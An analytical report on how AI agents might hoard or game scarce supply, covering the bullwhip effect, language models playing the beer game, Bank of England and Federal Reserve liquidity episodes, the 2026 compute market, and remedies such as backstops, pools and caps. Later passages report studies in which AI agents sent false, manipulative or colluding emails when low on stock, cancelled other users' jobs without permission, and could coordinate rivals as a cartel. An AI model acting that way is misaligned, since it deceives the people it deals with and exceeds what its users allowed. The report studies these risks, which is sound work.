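The Bank of England could see each bank's reserves every day. Nobody can see everyone's holdings of computing capacity, or of most goods, in this way. A cloud provider knows what its customers have reserved with it, but not with its competitors. A manufacturer usually sees only orders, and an order for 100 units could come from a customer that needs 100, one that needs 70 and wants a buffer of 30, or one that needs 50 and expects to receive half of what it asks for.

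### Orders larger than needs

The last of these customers is gaming a shortage. Suppose a supplier has 90 units and three customers that need 40 each. The supplier fills the same fraction of every order (proportional rationing), and customers pay only for what they receive.

| | Orders from A, B and C | Total orders | Deliveries to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All order what they need | 40, 40, 40 | 120 | 30, 30, 30 |
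| A inflates its order | 64, 40, 40 | 144 | 40, 25, 25 |
| A and B inflate, C cannot | 120, 120, 40 | 280 | 38.6, 38.6, 12.9 |
| All inflate | 120, 120, 120 | 360 | 30, 30, 30 |

Customer A can get everything it needs by ordering 64 units, at the expense of B and C. B and C have the same reason to inflate their orders, and if all three do so equally, say to 120 units each, each gets 30 units again. But the supplier now sees orders for 360 units when the real need is 120. If it triples its capacity, most of the new capacity will stand idle. If supply recovers to 150 units before the customers cut their orders, each receives 50 units, 10 more than it needs.

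*Supply Chain Networks* (2026) shows that honest ordering can last across a network of firms only if no firm that can order more has a supplier that is rationing. Otherwise orders rise, and firms that can't order more than they need, like C in the third row, get no more than they would under honest ordering and often less. Inflated orders can also cause shortages at suppliers that had enough. For example, a firm that raises its whole production plan to get one scarce part may order more of the parts that were plentiful. The incentive to inflate orders exists because suppliers divide their stock according to current orders, and a different allocation rule could remove it.

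Shortage gaming differs from hoarding because the extra units in the orders don't exist, so nobody is holding them. It becomes hoarding only if the supplier delivers more than a customer needs and the customer keeps the rest. Caution can lead to either one, and AI agents might escalate faster than people. An agent that expects to receive 62.5 percent of its order can find with one division that it should order 64 units. If suppliers accept new orders every few minutes, three such agents could go from the first row of the table to the last within an hour.

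Orders can also grow as they pass up a chain of suppliers, even if nobody fears a shortage. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a distributor each sell 100 units a week and try to keep two weeks of sales in stock. One week the shop sells 110. It has 90 units left and now needs 220 in stock, so it orders 130. The wholesaler ships 130, has 70 left and needs 260, so it orders 190. The distributor ships 190, has 10 left and needs 380, so it orders 370 from the factory. A 10 percent rise in the shop's sales has raised orders to the factory by 270 percent. If the shop keeps selling 110 units a week, its next order falls to 110, and the wholesaler sees demand drop.

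Economists call this growth in order swings the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang traced it in 1997 to four causes: firms treat each order as a sign of future demand, they order in batches, they respond to changing prices, and they inflate orders when they expect rationing. The example involves only the first cause. Its two-week stocks are ordinary buffers, but they amplify the swings because each firm resizes its buffer after a single week's sales.

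### AI agents in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer game, in which players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer once a week from the next firm up the chain and usually waits two weeks for a delivery. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill. They cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

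Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four positions. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model and compared the costs with those of student teams.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
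| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 |

Without any special help, Qwen had 77 percent lower costs than the students, and GPT-5 mini had 33 percent lower costs. The size of the advantage is approximate because the two comparisons imply different costs for the students, about 6,900 and 5,900. But the agents' results varied a great deal between identical runs. In one test, Long and colleagues had customers buy exactly 4 units every week, so any variation came entirely from the agents' own decisions. The agents' orders still differed from run to run, and the differences grew over time and further up the supply chain.

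Randomness in the models' answers does not seem to be the main cause. Long and colleagues had the model make each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the runs varied about as much as before. They blame systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and failing to count beer already on its way. An agent that fails to count what it has on order will keep ordering during a shortage and receive far too much when supply recovers, whether or not it is cautious.

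Limiting each agent's budget reduced costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama, but by only 3 percent for Qwen, which placed fewer extreme orders even without a limit. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Sharing stock levels helped little and often made the swings worse. It had made them smaller in Croson and Donohue's experiment with people, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats with language models. Making holdings more visible may therefore help less with AI agents than with people.

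The extra training in the last row of the table is also relevant to whether similar agents are dangerous. Long and colleagues trained one model on the experience of all four positions and put a copy in each. In this game, the four copies did better than four models trained separately, each on its own position's costs. The separate training made orders only slightly steadier, and extreme ones persisted. The most successful version of the shared training also scored each decision by the costs at its own position, so the advantage seems to come from learning about the whole chain. But these agents work in sequence and do not draw on the same supply, so copies competing for the last 90 units might do much worse.

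The beer game lacks the conditions for shortage gaming. Each supplier has only one customer, so it never has to choose whose order to cut, and in the standard game the factory can brew any amount. An agent may order too much in a panic, but it can't gain a larger share by doing so. A test of shortage gaming would need at least two customers for each supplier and a limit on production.

Here too, prompts can settle the result in advance. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) ran the beer game with risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. It defined risk aversion as prioritizing safe stock levels and "over-ordering to avoid stockouts." Large orders from the risk-averse agents therefore show that they follow instructions. The orders are still a warning to owners, who could easily write a similar sentence into their own agents' prompts.

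Agents that run low may also become less truthful. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. About 12.6 percent contained manipulation, collusion, threats or, most often, false claims. Low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds of such an email, which would raise a rate of 12 percent to about 18 percent. The study did not test hoarding, since the agents bought from outside suppliers and did not compete for a limited stock, and the link may not be causal. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a supplier rationing by stated need could trust what its customers tell it.

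### The auction of June 2007

Banks have faced the same problem as the three customers. The Bank of England auctioned reserves every week at its official interest rate, and banks bid only the quantity they wanted. If the total exceeded the amount on offer, the Bank of England scaled back all the bids, so each bank had to guess how much the others would bid.

A bank that needs £1 billion and expects total bids to be twice the amount on offer will bid for £2 billion. If other banks bid less than expected and the Bank of England fills three quarters of every bid, the bank gets £1.5 billion and will probably bid less the next week. Acharya and Merrouche describe how banks' guesses about one another can push total bids down from week to week until they no longer cover the amount on offer.

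This happened on June 28, 2007, six weeks before the crisis began. Bids fell £5.4 billion short of the amount on offer, about a third of the banks' combined reserve target of £16.4 billion. Before the auction, banks were lending to each other overnight against government bonds at 5.55 percent, close to the official rate of 5.5 percent. By 1:30 that afternoon, that overnight rate had risen to 6.75 percent.

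The Bank of England suggests a different reason for the low bids: banks may have expected market rates to fall further and hoped to borrow more cheaply later. The two explanations are compatible, and neither source tests them. Under either one, mistaken guesses about others were sufficient to leave banks short of reserves, although the central bank had offered enough and no bank had tried to build a larger buffer. The error was also the opposite of the one in the table of orders, so a group of agents that game an allocation rule may order too little as well as too much.

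The shortage lasted less than a week. On three days, banks borrowed from the Bank of England's emergency facility at one percentage point above the official rate. On July 4 the Bank offered another £24.4 billion overnight, banks bid for £32.6 billion, and market rates returned close to the official rate. No supplier of chips or pumps could have made up for a missed order so quickly. If AI agents misjudged each other's orders for goods that take months to make, the resulting shortage or glut could also last months.

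### The market for computing power in 2026

By October 2026, AI companies were competing hard for computing power, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* in The Wall Street Journal (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). Venture capital firms were attracting startups by offering access to chips, and rivals such as Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were working together to secure capacity. At Google, the AI researcher Noam Shazeer told a team that the company had cut its computing resources in favor of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

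Some hardware sat idle during the scramble. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a Business Insider report on internal emails from Amazon's cloud business. The company expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth in each following month, but some of its sites lacked the electricity to run them. It stored racks in warehouses, and one team complained that nobody had a clear forecast of when Amazon would install them. Previously, Amazon took ownership of racks only when they reached a data center. A spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice."

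This looks like hoarding, but whether it made the shortage worse depends on whether other buyers had the electricity to run the racks. A company with a powered building but no chips would have lost a month of computing for each month the racks sat in storage. If other buyers were also waiting for electricity, the racks would have sat in their warehouses instead, and Amazon would have taken no usable computing time from anyone. The emails TechSpot described concern only Amazon, so they don't show which was the case.

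Some startups are more like a bank that stops trusting the interbank market. They used to rent capacity from cloud companies and resell it without owning any chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that they were finding it harder to rent enough for their customers and that some had begun to buy chips. A company that replaces rented chips with its own no longer depends on renewing a lease, just as a bank that holds cash no longer depends on renewing a loan. The purchase adds to the company's buffer only if it buys more than it expects to use, and there is no sign of that in the article's summary.

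Rental prices then fell. Parekh cites an index of rental deals in which the price of Nvidia's B300 chip had dropped 24 percent between mid-October and late November, and that of the older H200 had dropped 16 percent since early November. SpaceX lowered its price for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and that SpaceX was already offering them to other customers, starting in early 2027, for about $5 per hour, below the market price of $6.53.

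IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Musk disputes this impression, saying Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more compute from SpaceX and that Google also wanted more. Anthropic executives had earlier told analysts that the arrangement would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Both sides have a commercial interest in what investors believe.

People running companies made all of these decisions, so the reports can show how the market for computing responds to a scramble, but not how cautious AI agents would behave in one.

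Idle capacity also doesn't show why a company reserved it. A company may reserve capacity as a precaution, to get ahead of competitors, or because it wrongly expects to need it. Suppose one company expects to need 100 servers and reserves 130 to be safe, while another expects to need 130 and reserves exactly that. If both end up using 100, an outsider sees 30 idle servers at each, but only the first company meant them as a buffer, while the second overestimated its needs. A third company might reserve 130 mainly to keep them from a competitor, which would be closer to cornering a market.

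Amazon seems to have bought early mostly because it was competing for future capacity and was unsure when the electricity would arrive. The startups that began to buy chips may have done so as a precaution. The AI developers that were passing rented servers on to others in December may have overestimated their needs, or may have rented extra as a precaution that they no longer needed. The Information says they may have overcommitted, which fits both explanations.

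Whatever the companies' motives, the resales are evidence against the premise that held supply doesn't return to those who need it. A company with idle servers loses their full rent every hour, so it has a strong reason to find another user, and these companies apparently tried. Some leased capacity can also return without a resale. According to Parekh, either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and others on 90 days' notice, though in Anthropic's case only from early 2027.

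However, the resales came to light weeks after rents had begun to fall, so they probably did little for companies that were looking for servers when they were hardest to find. The fall in rents also does not prove that earlier hoarding had caused the shortage, because supply was growing anyway. According to SemiAnalysis, new American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asia will probably send more of those chips to the United States.

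If AI agents took over such reservations, their owners could more easily find out whether spare capacity came from caution or from a bad forecast. Each time an agent reserved servers, it could record how many it expected to need and how many it added for safety. The record would distinguish a company that expected to need 100 servers and added a buffer of 30 from one that expected to use all 130. If owners were willing to share their records, they could also see whether many agents had raised their safety margins in the same week.

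## Backstops, shared reserves and other coordination

An agent will lower its safety margin only if it expects less harm from running short. Knowing that many other agents have raised their margins doesn't give it a reason to lower its own. A backstop reduces the expected harm by making it more likely that someone will supply the agent, and a shared reserve lets units that one agent doesn't need on a quiet day cover another's busy day. Published totals can show an alarmed agent that others still have units to lend. A single agent acting for all the owners doesn't have to guess what other owners' agents will do.

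The supply that must stand ready differs a lot between these arrangements. For the 100 agents, who each need 10 units on an average day, these amounts cover needs on 99 percent of days:

| Arrangement | Each agent holds | Common stock, independent needs | Total, independent needs | Total, fully correlated needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate buffers | 17.0 | 0 | 1,698 | 1,698 |
| Backstop that charges 10 per unit | 13.8 | 30 | 1,414 | 1,698 |
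| Mutual pool for shortfalls | 10.0 | 163 | 1,163 | 1,698 |
| One coordinator holds everything | 0 | 1,070 | 1,070 | 1,698 |

None of these arrangements saves anything if needs are fully correlated. The table has no row for published totals because they change what agents believe rather than how much they need.

Agents with a backstop keep smaller buffers, which is partly its purpose. The size of those buffers depends on the backstop's price. At 10 per unit, the agents request about 14 units from it on an average day. At 2 per unit, they keep no buffer and request about 120. A central bank can create enough money to meet such requests, but a company that promised servers at that price would need to have enough of them.

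### Emergency measures in 2007 and 2008

One of the Bank of England's measures let banks stray further from their reserve targets. Each bank earned interest on its reserves if its average balance over the month stayed within a set range of its target. Before the crisis that range was 1 percent either side, and the Bank of England later widened it to 30 percent. A bank with a target of £1 billion could then average anything from £700 million to £1.3 billion and still earn interest.

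Widening the band around banks' reserve targets could have made buffers smaller or larger. A bank that fell short of its target had less to lose, but a cautious bank could hold almost a third more than its target and still earn interest on it. The measure did not remove banks' reason for caution, and when Bear Stearns was failing in March 2008, the large British banks used the wider band to hold more.

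The Federal Reserve's Term Auction Facility, which began in December 2007, was closer to a backstop. Banks bid for loans of about a month against collateral. The study that linked these auctions to a total fall of 50 basis points in the three-month spread used daily changes in the spread. John Taylor and John Williams used its level instead and found no clear effect. Daily changes are the better test if each auction lowered the spread permanently, but using them can also attribute the effects of other news to the auctions. The evidence that the auctions lowered rates is therefore mixed, and lower rates would not show that banks lent more to one another.

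The auctions do provide good evidence of stigma. Banks could also borrow at a published rate from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing emergency facility, but Ashcraft and colleagues show that several auctions ended at a higher rate than the window was charging for loans of the same length. Banks probably paid more because many of them borrowed in each auction, so a loan revealed little about any one of them, whereas a bank that went to the discount window alone might have looked desperate.

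Stigma can make a backstop ineffective even if every agent trusts it to deliver. Suppose the backstop charges the 100 agents 10 per unit, but each agent thinks using it would also damage its reputation by the equivalent of 40 per unit. The agents will behave as if the price were 50 and hold about 16.2 units each. Together they will hold 1,616 units, which exceeds the pool of 1,500, so the shortage returns.

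On October 9, 2008, the Federal Reserve began paying interest on reserves. Unlike a backstop, this makes a buffer cheaper to hold. If the cost of holding a unit fell from 1 to 0.1, agents that expected to find a lender nine times in ten would hold 17 units instead of 13.8. The pool would then be too small even though no agent had become more worried. Interest on reserves can prevent a shortage only if the supply also grows, as it did in the United States.

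The Cato Institute's *Money Market Turmoil* points out that interest on reserves made them attractive to banks that had suddenly become risk-averse, and that bank lending did not expand. The interest may have contributed, but firms and households also wanted fewer loans in the recession.

Interest also makes it harder to tell a buffer from an investment. JPMorgan Chase cut its balance at the Federal Reserve from $409 billion at the end of 2023 to $63 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and put much of the money into government debt as interest rates fell. Duffie infers that much of the original balance was an investment rather than cash the bank needed for its operations.

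### September 2019

A large total supply does not guarantee that agents can borrow. In September 2019, US banks held almost $1.4 trillion in reserves, well over 100 times as much as before 2008. On September 16, companies paid their quarterly taxes and investors paid for new government bonds. These payments moved money from banks to the Treasury, and reserves fell by $65 billion that day. By September 17, the median rate on overnight loans backed by Treasury securities (repos) had risen by about 3 percentage points to more than 5 percent, and some borrowers paid 9 percent.

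Traders had known about both payments in advance, and similar ones had caused little trouble before. *The Market Events of Mid-September 2019* (Afonso, Cipriani and colleagues, 2021) argues that reserves had become scarce at some banks, even though the total was large, and that banks could not easily move them to where they were needed. It also finds that money market funds had cut back their repo lending, which made it more expensive for large dealers to pass cash on to borrowers.

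Hoarding may also have contributed to the jump in rates. Afonso and colleagues suggest that some lenders kept their cash because they did not understand the jump and thought they might need the money later. They do not measure how much of the increase this explains. Large American banks increased their net repo lending on both days, at much higher rates, so the market did not freeze.

The best evidence that the distribution of reserves matters comes from the timing of payments. *Reserves Were Not So Ample After All* (Copeland, Duffie and Yang, 2025) finds that the risk of a cash shortage depends on the reserves of the banks most active in the repo market. A shortage is more likely when payments to these banks have arrived late over the previous two weeks. Duffie reports that the ten most active banks waited about 11 minutes longer to receive half of the day's payments from the next 90 largest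 banks for each $100 billion less that those 90 held in their accounts that morning.

The longest payment delay in ten years of data occurred on September 17, 2019. Banks that expected to receive money late had a reason to hold on to their own, as they did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the 2021 version of the study concludes that a substantially larger supply of reserves would probably have prevented most or all of the delays and jumps in rates.

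Rules also kept some of the cash out of use. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required the largest banks to show that they could meet their cash needs from their own resources. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2019 that the bank's account at the Federal Reserve fell from $120 billion to $60 billion and back on an average day. The bank believed it had to hold enough to keep the account above zero even under extreme stress. Afonso and colleagues doubt that the regulations themselves were binding, because banks usually held more than the minimum, but they think banks' internal limits may have been.

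An owner could easily cause the same problem by telling an AI agent to always keep a minimum balance. If each of the 100 agents had to keep 3 units untouched, together they would want 1,684 units even when they expected to find a lender 90% of the time. The pool would be too small before any bad news arrived, and 300 of its units could not be used in an emergency.

### Making the promise believable

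The Federal Reserve's response to the 2019 episode shows how much a promise to keep lending adds to a single offer. Shortly after 9 a.m. on September 17, it offered to lend up to $75 billion overnight. Rates fell, but repos for the next day stayed expensive because traders didn't know whether it would repeat the offer. Their worries eased that afternoon, when the Federal Reserve announced another operation for the next morning. It later announced daily operations into October, followed by regular purchases of government debt. Afonso and colleagues conclude that a small increase in reserves, back to their early September level, was enough to bring rates under control.

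The Federal Reserve then created a permanent lending facility, but stigma has limited its use. On October 31, 2025, the median overnight repo rate was 22 basis points above the facility's rate. Dealers could have borrowed there and lent the money at a profit, yet they borrowed only about $50 billion, in a market where such loans total about $3 trillion a day. The profit would have been about $6,100 a day on each $1 billion, before the cost of the extra capital that regulators require, so even a little stigma is enough to outweigh it.

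British banks use the Bank of England's equivalent facility more heavily than American banks use the Federal Reserve's, even in absolute terms. The Bank of England lends for a week at its official rate, while the Federal Reserve lends overnight at a premium over the rate it pays on reserves. Duffie suggests that regular use would reduce stigma. An official at the European Central Bank describes its lending operations as part of banks' ordinary cash management, not as a backstop. Even if AI agents don't feel embarrassed, they could learn from other agents' records that borrowers who used emergency supply were more likely to fail. That inference would no longer be sound if many healthy agents also used it on ordinary days.

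Critics of easy lending worry that banks will come to depend on it. Before the crisis, the ten largest American banks alone overdrew their accounts at the Federal Reserve by an average of $120 billion a day. According to Money and Banking's *The Fed's Reserve Management Revisited*, the whole banking system now averages less than $5 billion, and the switch from overdrafts to reserves held in advance seems to be the main reason banks need so many reserves. Regulators reduced banks' dependence on overdrafts, but banks now depend on large reserves instead. Duffie describes a possible ratchet, in which banks with plentiful reserves put less effort into finding cash quickly and offer customers more credit lines, so they come to need even larger reserves.

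A payment queue can reduce the need for buffers without any lending. In the circle of ten banks that each owe $2 to the next, all ten can wait indefinitely for one another to pay. A queue that detects the circle can settle all the payments at once, so no bank has to pay first. The main payment systems of the euro area, Britain, Japan and Canada have queues that offset payments, but the Federal Reserve's largest system does not. Cash-management agents could use such a queue as banks do. A queue would help less with servers, because agents that are short of computing time rarely owe one another any.

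### Promising spare servers and parts

A promise to supply servers or parts must be backed by capacity that exists. For computing, a cloud provider is probably in the best position to make one. It can reclaim the capacity that it sells on interruptible terms, so it doesn't have to keep chips idle to back the promise. For spare parts, a distributor or a trade association could keep a common stock. An insurer could pay for the damage from a shortage, but the payment would not supply the part that a hospital needs to keep a pump running.

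Under a standby contract, an agent would pay a regular fee for the right to buy extra units at a set price. An agent that can rely only on its own buffer loses about 8 a day, on average, from holding extra units and occasionally running short. If it could always buy units at 10 each, it would keep a smaller buffer and lose about 5.3, so it would pay up to about 2.7 a day for the contract. A provider with 100 such customers would need about 30 units in reserve if their needs were independent. That reserve would cost it 0.3 a day per customer, far less than the most each customer would pay, so both sides could gain.

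If the customers' needs were fully correlated, the provider would need about 313 units instead of 30, and the gain would disappear. The provider might still sell the contracts, because it could collect fees for years before all its customers needed capacity at once. Customers should therefore ask how much capacity the provider has promised in total, how much it can reclaim at once, and whether one event could make all of them need it together. A contract with a cloud provider, for example, gives a company little protection against an outage at that same provider.

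With a mutual pool, the agents would not need an outside supplier. In the example, each agent keeps 10 units for its own use and contributes 1.63 to the pool. An agent can draw from the pool only when its need that day exceeds what it holds. The rule must prevent agents from drawing units to build a private buffer. Otherwise, the first 23 alarmed agents could take 7 units each and leave almost nothing for the rest.

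A shared reserve needs proof of each shortfall. An agent could show its current balance and the invoice due or the job waiting. Members should also disclose which suppliers, models and large customers they depend on, so that the reserve's operator can estimate how much their needs will rise at the same time. Otherwise the companies with the most dangerous exposures would have the strongest reason to join, and the safer ones would gradually leave.

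The best time to offer help depends on why agents are hoarding, as the models of Caballero and Krishnamurthy and of Gale and Yorulmazer show.

### Telling agents what is available

Published figures can stop a false alarm if they show that agents can still borrow. If the 100 agents had known that 116 units were unclaimed and that shortfalls totaled only about 14 units a day, they would have had good reason to ignore the rumor. But if only 7 units had been unclaimed, publishing that number could have started the rush.

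The events of September 2019 suggest publishing more than the total supply. Figures on delays are a useful addition because they show whether supply is reaching those who need it. A computing provider could publish how long customers wait for each kind of machine and how much capacity it can deliver today. An agent would learn more from these figures than from the number of chips in the country.

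Even accurate information can make many agents do the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had AI agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents each had a job left and one last chance to complete it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as out of service, but every agent also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

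If $m$ agents chose A and $b$ chose B, the number of completed jobs was

$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2).$$

Agents divided well between A and B would complete eight jobs. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all agents chose A, so they completed about six jobs while B was idle. Agents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned toward B and completed 4.9 jobs. If nine agents had each independently chosen A with a probability of 74 percent, they would have averaged 7.4 jobs. The agents had read the evidence correctly, but they had no way to divide the work. In the 1995 study *Adaptive Load Balancing*, much simpler learning agents that shared data also crowded onto the same lightly loaded resources.

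Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when every agent in a group got a different number, compared with 5.1 when they all got the same one. Gemini also did much better with different numbers, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending every job to A. When Haiku agents were explicitly told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, they completed about 7.5 jobs.

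These agents could not store capacity, so the experiment tests crowding rather than hoarding. It still suggests that publishing a list of lenders could lead many agents that are short of cash to apply to the one at the top. A matching service that sent each borrower to a particular lender would avoid this.

### One agent for everyone

Dividing a scarce supply is easier for one agent that sees every request. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, to a single agent that served all users. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. One researcher needed results for a product launch decision on Monday, while another was happy to wait until Friday.

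The jobs started automatically, so an agent had to stop some of them to save tokens for more important ones. Paliskara and colleagues measured the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent scored 64 percent, a team that could exchange messages scored 30 percent, and a team that could not scored 7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

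The teams failed because many of their agents did nothing while the budget went to jobs that never finished, not because agents hoarded. In teams of four, 66 percent of the agents built on Sonnet took some action, compared with only 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, though the users who lost their jobs would probably have objected.

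Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the version and the size of the team. When the lead had to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. But the comparison favors the lead, because its instructions were to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent's ended with "Do your best for everyone."

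One version of the experiment included something close to a rule against hoarding. The lead agent had to name the specific risk that any reserve covered and set a time for releasing it. Together, this rule and one telling the other agents to accept the lead's decisions changed the average score by less than one percentage point. But the agents' main fault was letting unimportant jobs run, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the rule would work on agents that hold too much back.

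A clear order of priority may be enough without a coordinator. In another environment, four agents tried to get software fixes tested and approved before a deadline. With Opus, a single agent achieved 92 percent of the possible value and the team achieved 81 percent. Once the team's agents knew the release manager's order of priority, the team reached about 97 percent, whether or not it had a lead. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised Opus teams from about 70 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent without those instructions.

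If agents in a market for cash or servers knew the order in which they would be served, those near the front would no longer have to prepare for being last, but those near the back would have a stronger reason to hold their own supply. A coordinator could give owners the same reason to keep theirs. In *Worse Together*, the lead's instructions described giving a team nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome." Researchers in one laboratory might accept that, but a company would probably not hand its servers to a coordinator without a guaranteed minimum.

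Rival companies have a further reason to be cautious about sharing an agent, because it could coordinate them as a cartel. Suppose one agent rents servers for three competing firms. It can divide a scarce supply sensibly among them, but it can also see that all three would pay less if they bid less, or earn more if they all served fewer customers. If it is told to do its best for everyone, it has a reason to act on this even if no owner suggests it. Separate agents that communicate freely may collude too. When Li and colleagues had agents run competing vending machines, some of the agents' emails involved collusion.

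A reserve pool shared by rivals needs far less information than a cartel does. Its operator has to know who is short today and who has spare units, but not what anyone charges customers or plans to sell next month. The operator can collect each firm's figures privately and publish only totals, although in a pool of two, each member could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The operator also should not compete with the members, because it could then gain by refusing to help one of them. This is a problem because much of the spare capacity a pool would need belongs to cloud companies that sell their own AI services.

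## Caps and charges on holdings

Companies that refuse to share a reserve can still drain a supply that others depend on. A supplier or regulator could limit how much each agent holds, or charge agents for what they hold. The argument for either measure is that the holder of an idle unit bears only part of the loss it causes the group.

The cost that a holder imposes on other agents depends on how much is left in the pool. In the example of the 100 agents that never lend from their buffers, adding one more unit to a buffer harms almost nobody while the pool still has 116 units. When the pool has only 7, it has a roughly 40 percent chance of running out on a given day, and each missing unit costs some agent 100. An extra idle unit therefore costs the other agents about 40 on average, while its holder still pays 1.

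If agents lent freely at a market price, an agent that kept a unit would forgo the income from lending it, and most of the gap would close. The case for a limit on holdings is strongest when lending has stopped.

### When cash makes sellers look suspicious

Malherbe (2014), in *Self-fulfilling liquidity dry-ups*, describes a different way one agent's cash can harm others. The more cash sellers hold, the less buyers will pay, because a seller that doesn't need the money is more likely to be getting rid of a bad asset.

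The equations in the earlier, 2009 version of Malherbe's *Self-fulfilling Liquidity Dry-ups* can produce two very different outcomes from the same starting point. Suppose each investor has 1 unit to divide between cash and a project, which is equally likely to turn out well and eventually pay 2 or turn out badly and pay 0.6. Halfway through, investors privately learn which kind of project they own, and they also want to spend some money.

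If nobody holds cash, owners of good projects must sell half of what they own to spend, while owners of bad projects sell everything. One claim in three on the market is good, so buyers pay about 1.07. Selling then brings in more than a unit of cash would have, so investors were right to hold none. But if investors expect a price of 0.6, they put about 61 percent of their money in cash. Owners of good projects then don't need to sell, so only bad projects reach the market and the price is 0.6, as expected. The average investor ends up with 1.12 units instead of 1.30.

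Malherbe concludes that requiring financial institutions to hold liquid assets may backfire, but it doesn't necessarily follow that cash should be capped. The 2009 paper recommends a public guarantee. In this example, if the government promised to buy claims at slightly more than 1, nobody would want cash and claims would sell for 1.07 on the market. The government wouldn't have to buy any, so the guarantee would cost nothing.

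The mechanism requires sellers to know more than buyers about what they are selling. This is true of business loans and perhaps of used equipment, but much less true of server time, because a customer can test a server within minutes.

### A fixed cap

A cap can stop a rush before it empties the pool. How the cap affects the 100 agents depends on how low it is and whether the units it frees can reach the agents that run short.

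| Cap per agent | Left in the pool | Agents short on an average day | Units they lack before borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 13.8 | 116 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 300 | 25 | 45 |

With a cap of 15, the pool is empty and can't supply the 6 missing units. With a cap of 13.8, more agents run short, but the pool can easily cover them all if it can deliver the same day and their needs are independent. If it can't deliver that quickly, the lower cap more than doubles the shortage.

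Supermarkets in many countries tried something similar in March 2020 by limiting how many packs of toilet paper each customer could buy. If a shop has 100 packs, a limit of two lets at least 50 customers buy some. But the limit applied to each purchase, not to what a household had at home, so the same shopper could return the next day or visit another shop. Shelves later filled up again, but this is only weak evidence that the limits worked, because deliveries had increased and many households had already bought all they could store.

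Computing clusters have used caps for much longer. Kant, a scheduling system for large AI clusters, gives each group of users a quota of GPUs, sometimes with separate quotas for different chip models (*Kant*, 2025). Public cloud companies also limit how many machines of each kind a new account can rent until the customer asks for more.

Quotas can leave capacity idle. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepShare*, monitored a university cluster of 219 GPUs, divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Over one week, the GPUs ran at an average of 19.8 percent of their computing capacity. Jobs arrived in bursts during the day and waited once their group's quota was full, even if another group's GPUs were free. The median wait was 47 minutes for short jobs, which typically ran for less than half an hour. The quotas were only part of the problem, because the cluster also served jobs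 in order of arrival and gave whole GPUs to jobs that could have shared one.

### A charge on idle holdings

An agent facing a charge can keep a large buffer if it values the protection enough. Suppose the 100 agents no longer expect to be able to borrow, and each wants 17 units. A charge of about 4 for every unit still unused at the end of the day would reduce each agent's buffer to 15, and a charge of 10 would reduce it to 13.8. At the higher charge, each agent would pay about 40 a day, far more than the roughly 8 it loses from relying on its own buffer. A regulator would therefore probably have to return the money in equal shares, or let each agent hold some units for free and charge only for the rest.

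Norway adopted a charge with a free allowance in October 2011. Banks had earned the central bank's main interest rate on all their reserves, so they had little reason to lend them. Under the new system, reserves above a bank's quota earned one percentage point less. A bank that was 1 billion kroner over its quota lost about 27,000 kroner a night. According to Norges Bank's *Quotas in the system for the management of bank reserves* (2012), the quotas added up to 45 billion kroner, while the central bank aimed to keep total reserves at around 35 billion. All reserves could therefore earn the full rate if banks over their quotas lent the excess to banks below theirs.

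Akram and Findreng (2017), in *Norwegian interbank market's response to changes in liquidity policy*, used payment records to identify overnight loans. They found that average daily lending between banks rose from about 5 billion to 15 billion kroner after the change, and the number of banks taking part on an average day rose from 8 to 13. Overnight rates had nearly always been above the central bank's main rate but were nearly always below it afterwards, which suggests that holders had become keen to lend.

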